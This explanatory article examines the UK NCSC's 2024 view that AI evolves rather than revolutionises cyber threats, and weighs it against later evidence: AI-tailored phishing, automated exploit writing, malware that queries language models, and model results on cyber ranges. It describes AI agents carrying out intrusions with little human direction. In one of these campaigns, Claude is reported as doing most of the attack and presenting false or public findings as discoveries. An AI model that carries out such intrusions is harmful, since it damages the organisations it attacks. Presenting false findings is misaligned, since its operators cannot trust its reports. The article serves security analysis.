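# "Evolution, not revolution": the view that AI intensifies existing cyber threats

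## What the 2024 assessment said and what it assumed

"Evolution, not revolution" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) makes known ways of breaking into computers faster, cheaper and more widely available, but does not create new ones and, in the near term, does not transform the threat. Its best-known statement is *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and is the country's technical authority on cyber security. The assessment drew on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence behind it. They can still examine what it predicted, for which attackers, and on what conditions.

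### The stages of an intrusion

The NCSC made separate forecasts for different stages of an attack, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. A criminal group looking for firms that might pay a ransom begins with reconnaissance, which means researching targets to find ways in. It finds a furniture maker whose email server has a known vulnerability, a software flaw that is already public and has a fix, which the firm has not installed. The group could enter with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Instead it uses social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information, and sends a phishing message that persuades a clerk to give up a password.

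The group now controls one machine. From there it spreads to others in the same network (lateral movement) until it reaches the servers that hold contracts and customer records. It copies the valuable files out (exfiltration), then runs ransomware, which is malicious software (malware) that encrypts the firm's data. The group demands money for the key, and more for not publishing what it stole.

Other models divide the sequence differently. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) describes four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Security specialists refer to attackers' methods as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).

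*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by the NCSC and the National Crime Agency (NCA), describes ransomware crime as a supply chain rather than the work of a single gang. One criminal may gather passwords, a broker may sort them and sell the promising ones, and a third party may rent the ransomware from a fourth. Criminals mostly collect access in bulk and then look for victims who seem able to pay. They rarely need a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists yet, because so many machines lack fixes that are already available. Once a software maker releases an important fix, an exploit for the flaw usually circulates on criminal forums within a week. The two agencies concluded that most incidents result from missing fixes, weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. The evolution view therefore doesn't imply that AI is harmless, since AI can do a great deal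 of damage by improving ordinary methods that already work this well.

### The judgements and their odds

The NCSC's central judgement in January 2024 was that the threat to 2025 would come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing tactics, techniques and procedures. It said that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree, and that AI was making reconnaissance and social engineering more effective and harder to detect. It also expected AI to make attacks easier for novices and to contribute to ransomware attacks.

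Many of these statements contain a probability word with an official meaning. British intelligence analysts share a "yardstick" of seven terms, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the probability range for each. The right-hand column below pairs the terms with judgements from the 2024 assessment.

| Term | Approximate probability | A judgement from January 2024 |
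|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | (not used) |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | (not used) |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% | Highly capable states hold enough malware to train an AI that writes undetectable malware |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% | Criminals' use of AI to gain access adds to the ransomware threat |
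| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | Sophisticated uses stay with attackers who have good data, expertise and resources |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% | The volume and impact of attacks rise over two years |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence body that developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s, says a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

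Some of the judgements are less reassuring than they sound. In the table, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and one in three, and for the advanced uses of AI it covered only the eleven months to the end of 2024. Other forecasts ran for eighteen months or two years, so anyone scoring them has to check the dates of each. The NCSC has since published a follow-up assessment covering the period to 2027. The central judgement about evolution has no probability word attached. Nor did the NCSC publish a confidence rating, the separate grade of high, moderate or low that the UK government uses to express how sound the basis of a judgement is and how easily it might change. A rating would have been useful because AI is changing so quickly.

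### Who gains, and at which stage

The assessment centers on a table of uplift, the improvement in an attacker's ability from using AI. The NCSC sorted attackers into three classes and estimated the uplift for each in five activities.

| Attackers | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Tools, such as malware and exploits | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
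| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | No uplift | Uplift |

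The NCSC's scale runs from minimal uplift through moderate uplift and plain "uplift" to significant uplift, so an entry that just reads "uplift" is a bigger gain than a moderate one. In reconnaissance, the NCSC therefore expected novices to gain more than the best state hackers. The ratings describe changes in capability, so novices may still be far behind state agencies after making the larger gain.

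Phishing shows the largest effect because language models write without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that used to give a false message away. Attackers with no skill benefit most. Exfiltration improves for attackers of every skill level, since a model that summarises documents quickly can pick out the few files worth stealing, such as the furniture maker's contracts among thousands of invoices. Lateral movement hardly changes. The NCSC thought it would continue to rely on human expertise, as would finding vulnerabilities and writing malware and exploits.

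The column for tools is harder to interpret. In the text, the NCSC held that any limited uplift in these areas would very probably be confined to attackers who were already capable, but in the table novices gain more than organised crime groups. This may be because the NCSC also expected mid-level attackers to pass AI-enabled tools down to novices, though it did not give this explanation itself. Elsewhere, the NCSC described some gains as "moderate" in the text but listed them only as "uplift" in the table. Because no measurements support the labels, the table is best read as a rough ordering of where the NCSC expected AI to matter.

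Shortages of data, expertise and money explain the unevenness. The NCSC reasoned that AI could produce malware that evades current security filters only if it was trained on good examples of exploits, and few attackers have a large collection of those. Advanced uses also required people who understood both AI and intrusion, and the money to pay them. Phishing required none of this because publicly available models were already good enough for it.

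The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a serious attacker has to build or train its own AI. If a general model, bought off the shelf or downloaded free, can do advanced work without special training, the data barrier falls and much of the unevenness disappears. The NCSC partly anticipated this. It judged that there was a realistic possibility that the barriers would matter less as more sophisticated models spread, and that capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. It also expected a feedback loop in which stolen data would improve the AI that attackers use in later operations. On the day of publication, the NCSC relayed the NCA's analysis that criminals had already begun selling generative AI as a service.

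### Two limits, and what defenders would do

The whole assessment assumed that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur during the period. The NCSC asked readers to keep this assumption under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and zero-day exploits. The evolution view was therefore conditional from the start, and it is hard to tell when the condition fails. The NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave as an example artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. This definition is close to circular, and it doesn't make clear whether a system would count if it were extremely good at hacking but left the rest of society much as it was.

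Elsewhere in the UK government, analysts had put more stress on surprise. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, first issued in October 2023, said that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations and warned that unforeseen threats would almost certainly emerge. It also forecast that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, which again leaves a chance of at least one in four.

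The assessment's other limit was its scope, which excluded attacks on AI systems themselves and the risks organisations take on when they build AI into their networks. Yet this is the area where the NCSC had been most willing to call threats new. Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, warned in a June 2023 speech, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House* (2023), that machine learning "introduces an entirely new category of attack", in which someone manipulates the data a system learns from so that certain inputs later make it misbehave. Leaving such attacks out is reasonable in a paper about how attackers use AI, but it means that "AI creates no new threats" is a much broader claim than the one the NCSC made.

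The NCSC expected defenders' use of AI to offset AI's effect on the threat, through better detection of attacks and software that is more secure by design. It did not estimate how large the offset would be and called for more work to find out. But it expected AI to make two everyday defences harder. Even experts would struggle to tell a genuine email or password request from a false one. Network managers already had less and less time to install a fix before somebody exploited the flaw, and AI would very probably shorten that time further.

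The NCSC also said that more attacks, of greater complexity and impact, would be signs that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a weak test, because both the number of attacks and the number recorded can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) shows that reports of attacks rose by almost 64% in a year, to 2,005, and the NCSC attributed the rise to a change in how it collected the data.

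### From assessment to slogan

In the NCSC's press release, published the same day as the assessment, Cameron said that the emergent use of AI in attacks was "evolutionary not revolutionary" and that it enhanced existing threats such as ransomware but did not transform the risk landscape in the near term. The word "revolutionary" does not occur in the assessment itself.

The idea predated the phrase. In the June 2023 speech, Cameron expected adversaries to use AI to improve their existing tradecraft. In October, the UK government judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. In November, the NCSC applied the same judgment to cyber security in its annual review, saying AI was "more likely to amplify existing cyber threats than create wholly new ones". Both the government and the NCSC added that AI would sharply increase the speed and scale of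 some attacks.

Cameron's version is catchier, but it turns the comparison of likelihoods into a flat statement and drops the qualification about speed and scale. It also joins two claims that need not both be true. AI might transform the risk just by enhancing existing methods enough.

### What counts as new

Much of the disagreement about the evolution view turns on the word "new", which people use in at least four senses.

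The weakest sense of "new" is a new instance of a known technique. A zero-day is new because its victims have had no chance to fix that particular flaw, but the flaw may well be of a familiar kind, and attackers may use it in a familiar way. When the NCSC described common attacks in 2016, a US government database had recorded nearly 8,000 software vulnerabilities in the previous twelve months. Each was new, but a new vulnerability is not necessarily a new kind of threat. An AI that finds new flaws of old kinds, even in large numbers, does not contradict the claim that existing TTPs are evolving.

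The "evolution, not revolution" view would be wrong if AI produced a new technique, meaning a way of attacking that defenders have not met before and that their existing categories do not cover. The manipulation of training data, mentioned in Cameron's speech, is one example.

A threat can also be new because the attacker or the target is new. In 2023 the NCSC described a "new class of Russian cyber adversary", made up of groups that sympathise with the Russian state, act out of ideology and may not answer to anyone. Their methods were mostly old, such as flooding websites with traffic or defacing them, but the attackers were new and unpredictable. AI could also create new kinds of attacker, by turning unskilled people into competent intruders or by carrying out intrusions with little human direction. AI systems are also a new kind of target.

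The last sense is a speed or scale that defeats existing defences. Suppose the furniture maker installs fixes once a month, and attackers used to need six weeks to find the firm. If AI cuts the six weeks to two days, the monthly routine no longer protects the firm, even though the attackers are using the same techniques. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most steps of an attack used to require skilled people, and AI that substitutes for them could remove that limit on the number of attacks. Attackers have also had to choose between crude attacks on many victims and careful attacks on a few. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls the end of that trade-off a "qualitative shift", because AI agents could tailor an attack to each victim and still attack a great many.

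Brundage, Avin and colleagues had already made some of these distinctions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They separated the expansion of existing threats from the introduction of new ones, and both from changes in the typical character of attacks. But they counted as new any attack that relied on AI for tasks "otherwise impractical for humans", and a task can be impractical simply because nobody could hire enough people to do it. By that test, a large enough increase in scale counts as a new threat. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that searching for dramatic new capabilities can draw attention away from gradual changes in common TTPs, which could themselves shift the balance between attack and defence.

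The NCSC's own use of "transformational" supports taking scale seriously. In the same annual review in which it expected AI mainly to amplify existing threats, it judged that the spread of commercial hacking tools would "almost certainly be transformational", because they lower the barrier to entry and give states and criminals capabilities they could not otherwise acquire. This judgement did not depend on the tools containing any new technique. Two months later, the NCSC forecast that AI would also lower the barrier for novices, but Cameron called the result evolutionary.

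## How AI has changed real attacks, stage by stage

The NCSC's 2024 table was a forecast that can now be checked against nearly three years of real intrusions. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that build AI. Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (which makes Gemini), OpenAI and Microsoft look for criminals and spies among their own users and publish what they find. Each firm mainly sees misuse of its own products, so attackers who run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a private machine don't appear in any firm's figures. Google sees somewhat more because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims.

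One of the larger counts covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them (about 560) used AI to write malware and 6.5% (about 54) used it for lateral movement. The count includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and the percentages reflect what users asked for, which may differ from what helped them. By September 2026 Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that all attackers use AI "in some capacity", as IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported, so it is more useful to ask where in an attack AI makes a difference.

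### Reconnaissance and social engineering

Before a targeted attack, attackers used to spend hours or days reading company websites and staff profiles to learn who handles the money and who has administrator rights. Language models shorten this research. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers asking models for the hierarchy of finance, security and personnel departments at large firms, and for the outside companies those firms deal with. One attacker asked for the exact make and model of a particular person's computer and for photographs of that person using it.

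Some attackers go further and use agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself. The same analysts found a suspected Chinese group using agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The agents looked for weaknesses and checked them with little supervision. Another China-linked group tried and failed to design an agent for this kind of work, CyberInsider reported from Google's findings for the third quarter of 2026. People still have to decide which targets are worth attacking and catch the model's factual errors.

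Attackers use research on their targets to tailor each phishing message, which used to take a person's time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues measured what happens when a model does this work. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

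| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular: a generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts, for that recipient | 54% |
| AI alone, including the research on the recipient | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The groups averaged about 25 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The gap between generic and tailored emails is too large to dismiss that way. The experiment is old by now, and a click is only the start of a break-in. But it shows that AI helps attackers by writing emails as good as an expert's without needing the expert. This is probably the stage of an attack that leaves the least for a skilled person to do.

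Newer evidence is mixed. Government-backed groups used AI especially for reconnaissance and social engineering in late 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Among Anthropic's banned accounts, however, the use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%, which Mishcon de Reya take as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. But phishers may simply have switched to free models, which are good enough for the job and don't carry the risk of a ban from Anthropic.

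### The race between fix and attack

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what flaw the fix repairs. They then try to build a working exploit, which used to take a specialist, before customers install the fix.

Attackers were getting faster at exploiting vulnerabilities well before AI could help them much. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. AI models in those years were poor at writing exploits, so other causes must explain most of the fall.

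AI can now exploit recently patched software flaws without human involvement. In November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what its analysts believe is the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a group of agents that watches widely used software for fixes, infers the flaw from each one, writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. A few weeks earlier, Google had said it had not seen anyone run a fully autonomous operation of this kind with zero-days.

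Specialists have compared fixed and unfixed code for decades, but the hackers automated the work and did it without a specialist. This matters most to organisations that install fixes monthly, like the furniture maker. However, these tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces for investigators.

Several counts suggest that exploited flaws are becoming a more common way in:

- Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of breaches, found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, Mishcon de Reya report. Exploits overtook stolen passwords as the leading cause.
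- On Google's cloud service, flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% of break-ins in the second half of 2025 and 2.9% in the first half. Attackers mostly used known vulnerabilities, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*.
- Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, as Otto notes. The monthly figure had been 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025.

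None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The cloud data cover only some customers, and one flaw in popular software can swing the share for half a year. The August figure covers just one month. The trend is consistent with AI speeding up exploit writing, but also with a chance cluster of flaws in widely used products, or with better detection.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular administration tool. Tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score suggested that AI had written the code. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attacker needed a valid password first, so the attack would still have depended on ordinary password theft. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack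 before it began.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Emergency fixes followed on 21 October 2026. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

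*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Attempts rose sharply after the release. Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google judged that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts similarly said that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

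By 26 October the flaws were proven exploitable, but no one had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a researcher who recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to break into. A laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. One security company withdrew its statement that the flaws had let attackers into a European government agency.

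Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one monitoring firm had seen at least six successful exploitations, and that the security company Dream had described a suspected Chinese campaign that compromised 24 firewalls. The group behind the campaign had written its own exploit for one make of firewall and narrowed about 19,000 firewalls visible from the internet to 240 targets.

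The case supports the evolution view in one respect. AI made it very easy to produce something that looked like an exploit, but writing a reliable one still took expertise. The experts had AI too, though. Dream found signs that the attackers had installed Anthropic's coding agent and used two Chinese models. Expertise also stops being a barrier once someone has written a working exploit and others can get it. The security firm Trail of Bits had a private exploit that its chief executive described as working on standard systems, and a leak would have made it available to everyone. These two flaws were also unusually hard to exploit, so the quiet outcome is little evidence of what would happen with an easy one.

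### Malware, and malware that queries a model

Writing malware used to take a programmer, and keeping it useful took more programming, because security software is updated to recognise each version. AI shortens both jobs. Google Threat Intelligence Group found two programs used against Ukrainian organisations in which AI models had added harmless code to hide the harmful part. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Attackers can generate as much of this filler as they want. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, get it onto the victim's machine and test that it works.

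Some malware now sends requests to a language model while it runs and acts on the answers, so the harmful commands need not be in the file that a security program inspects, as they are in ordinary malware. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described such tools as "a new operational phase of AI abuse", but the examples were at very different stages of development. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* distinguishes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used in live operations, from PROMPTFLUX, an experiment that tried to rewrite its own code with help from Gemini.

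According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an Android program called PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe. Its operators can give it a new goal without rewriting the program.

This is the best candidate so far for a new technique in the strict sense, though parts of it are familiar. Malware has changed its own code to escape detection since about 1990, and attackers have long steered infected devices remotely. PROMPTSPY uses a model to steer them. Malware that depends on a company's model has a weakness, because it stops working properly when the company closes the account. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY. That defence would fail against malware that used an open-weight model on the attacker's own server.

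### Inside the network

Once inside a network, intruders used to explore by hand, trying passwords and working out which machines connected to which while avoiding alarms. The NCSC expected AI to make almost no difference to this work. Attackers' use of AI for lateral movement is no longer negligible, but it still appears to be a minority use, found in 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned.

Exfiltration used to involve a lot of sorting by hand. Google's researchers found a criminal server where an AI-based system organised more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys and checked which worked, CyberInsider reported. In another case, an attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud account used agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents fixed errors as they went and collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. Google's researchers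 saw no new hacking technique in this, and stressed the speed and lack of supervision.

The most disputed case covers nearly every stage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data by value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in.

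Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Sceptics had several objections. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers or confirm the story. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that attackers could get such obedient work out of a model that often frustrated everyone else. The campaign also relied mostly on freely available tools that defenders already knew. And the 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure difficulty. If the remaining work included choosing the victims and catching the model's errors, that work may have mattered most. By contrast, *Crossing the Autonomy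 Threshold* (2025), from Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, treated the campaign as proof that autonomous attackers had arrived and called for companies to change how they defend themselves immediately.

A year later, Tentler's objection looks weaker than Beaumont's. Google's report of an attack with no human involved came from a different company and concerned different attackers, so it is no longer reasonable to doubt that models can do this work outside a laboratory. The complaint about missing evidence and the observation about tools both still stand, and the 2025 campaign was new because a model was operating those tools.

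### Familiar entry points and the effect of scale

The best evidence for continuity comes from data on victims. In the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began when attackers exploited an internet-facing application, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Attackers routinely used all four methods long before language models.

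The 88% is good evidence that AI has not opened many new routes into large organisations, but the categories are too broad to show how much AI has increased attacks through existing routes. If an agent writes an exploit an hour after a fix comes out and uses it on a company's website, the incident falls into the first of the four categories, just as it would if a person had taken a month to write the exploit.

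In a hypothetical case, a gang sends 1,000 tailored phishing emails a month, each to a different firm, and breaks into ten of the firms, a success rate of 1%. If AI lets the gang send ten times as many emails and doubles its success rate to 2%, it will break into 200 firms a month, twenty times as many, although an investigator who examined any one of the break-ins would find nothing new.

The multiplication holds only if the gang can carry out the rest of the attack at the same pace. If its skilled members can work through no more than 30 networks a month, it will have a way into 200 networks but only 30 real victims, three times as many as before. Something like this may have happened in the firewall campaign that Dream described. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruders only left themselves a way back in, while they concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to a US government-affiliated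 organisation. They may have wanted only those two. But if they lacked skilled people's time, AI that can handle lateral movement would increase the number of victims more than AI that writes more emails.

More attempts can also come with a lower success rate, as the flood of broken PHP exploits showed. A gang that made a hundred times as many attempts, each a hundredth as likely to work, would end up with the same number of victims.

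## What AI can do in tests: unknown flaws and whole intrusions

In 2024 the NCSC expected that skilled people would still be needed to find and exploit software flaws, and to spread through a network after breaking in. The strongest models of 2026 do both in tests without human help, which is the best evidence against the evolution view. This casts doubt on the reasoning behind the forecast, which was that advanced attacks need scarce expertise. It doesn't show that the forecast itself was wrong, because it only ran to 2025.

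### Finding flaws and exploiting them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. AI News reported that the model found this flaw and built a working exploit with no human involvement after the first instruction.

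Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the organisations included large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

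Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into partial exploits and then combine these into complete attacks.

The public evidence for a jump is also much better for exploits. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was two or three months ahead.

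It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so organisations were also searching much harder than before. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it from scratch. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that people had already audited heavily and scanned with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

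Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, so a person does not have to.

Most of these results are new examples of familiar kinds of flaw and attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers but reported no entirely new classes of vulnerability. The number of flaws AI can find matters more than whether they are of a new kind. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, software users would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

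### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. Until the summer of 2026 its strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the "High" level for cyber security, OpenAI said. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

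- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit writing, but it might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system. OpenAI did not explain how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the condition about zero-days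 rules out human help.

Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, worked with OpenAI on a separate evaluation. Its main test, FrontierCyber, contains 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
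| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only rough predictions. The overall jump is still large, and a success means breaking into a product that people use. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device, among other targets. It also exploited a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past that protection.

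Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating, but both could be correct, because the two evaluations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's examples show that the model can defeat some well-protected systems, but Irregular's results are a reason not to assume it can defeat most of them.

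The improvement was also uneven. On small, self-contained tasks that tested evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Not every new model brings a large improvement, either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

### How a cyber range works

An exploit can get an intruder into one system, but the intruder still has to get from there to something valuable. Testers study the whole intrusion in a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and accounts. They give the model access to one machine and a goal, such as taking over the network. The model enters a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It continues until it reaches the goal or its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

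A modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that rarely completes an intrusion into one that usually does. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish the whole sequence only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On average it completed 22 steps, while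 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 soon finished the range as well, so the advance was not limited to one company. Neither model could finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computing. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

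AISI also tracks how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Because there were so few long tasks and the scores were so high, AISI could no longer determine the model's limit.

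However, both ranges were easy targets because AISI had built an attack route into each, no defenders were present, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore applied to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate zones for office work, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a way in. It told the models only to gain administrative control of the research zone.

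AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

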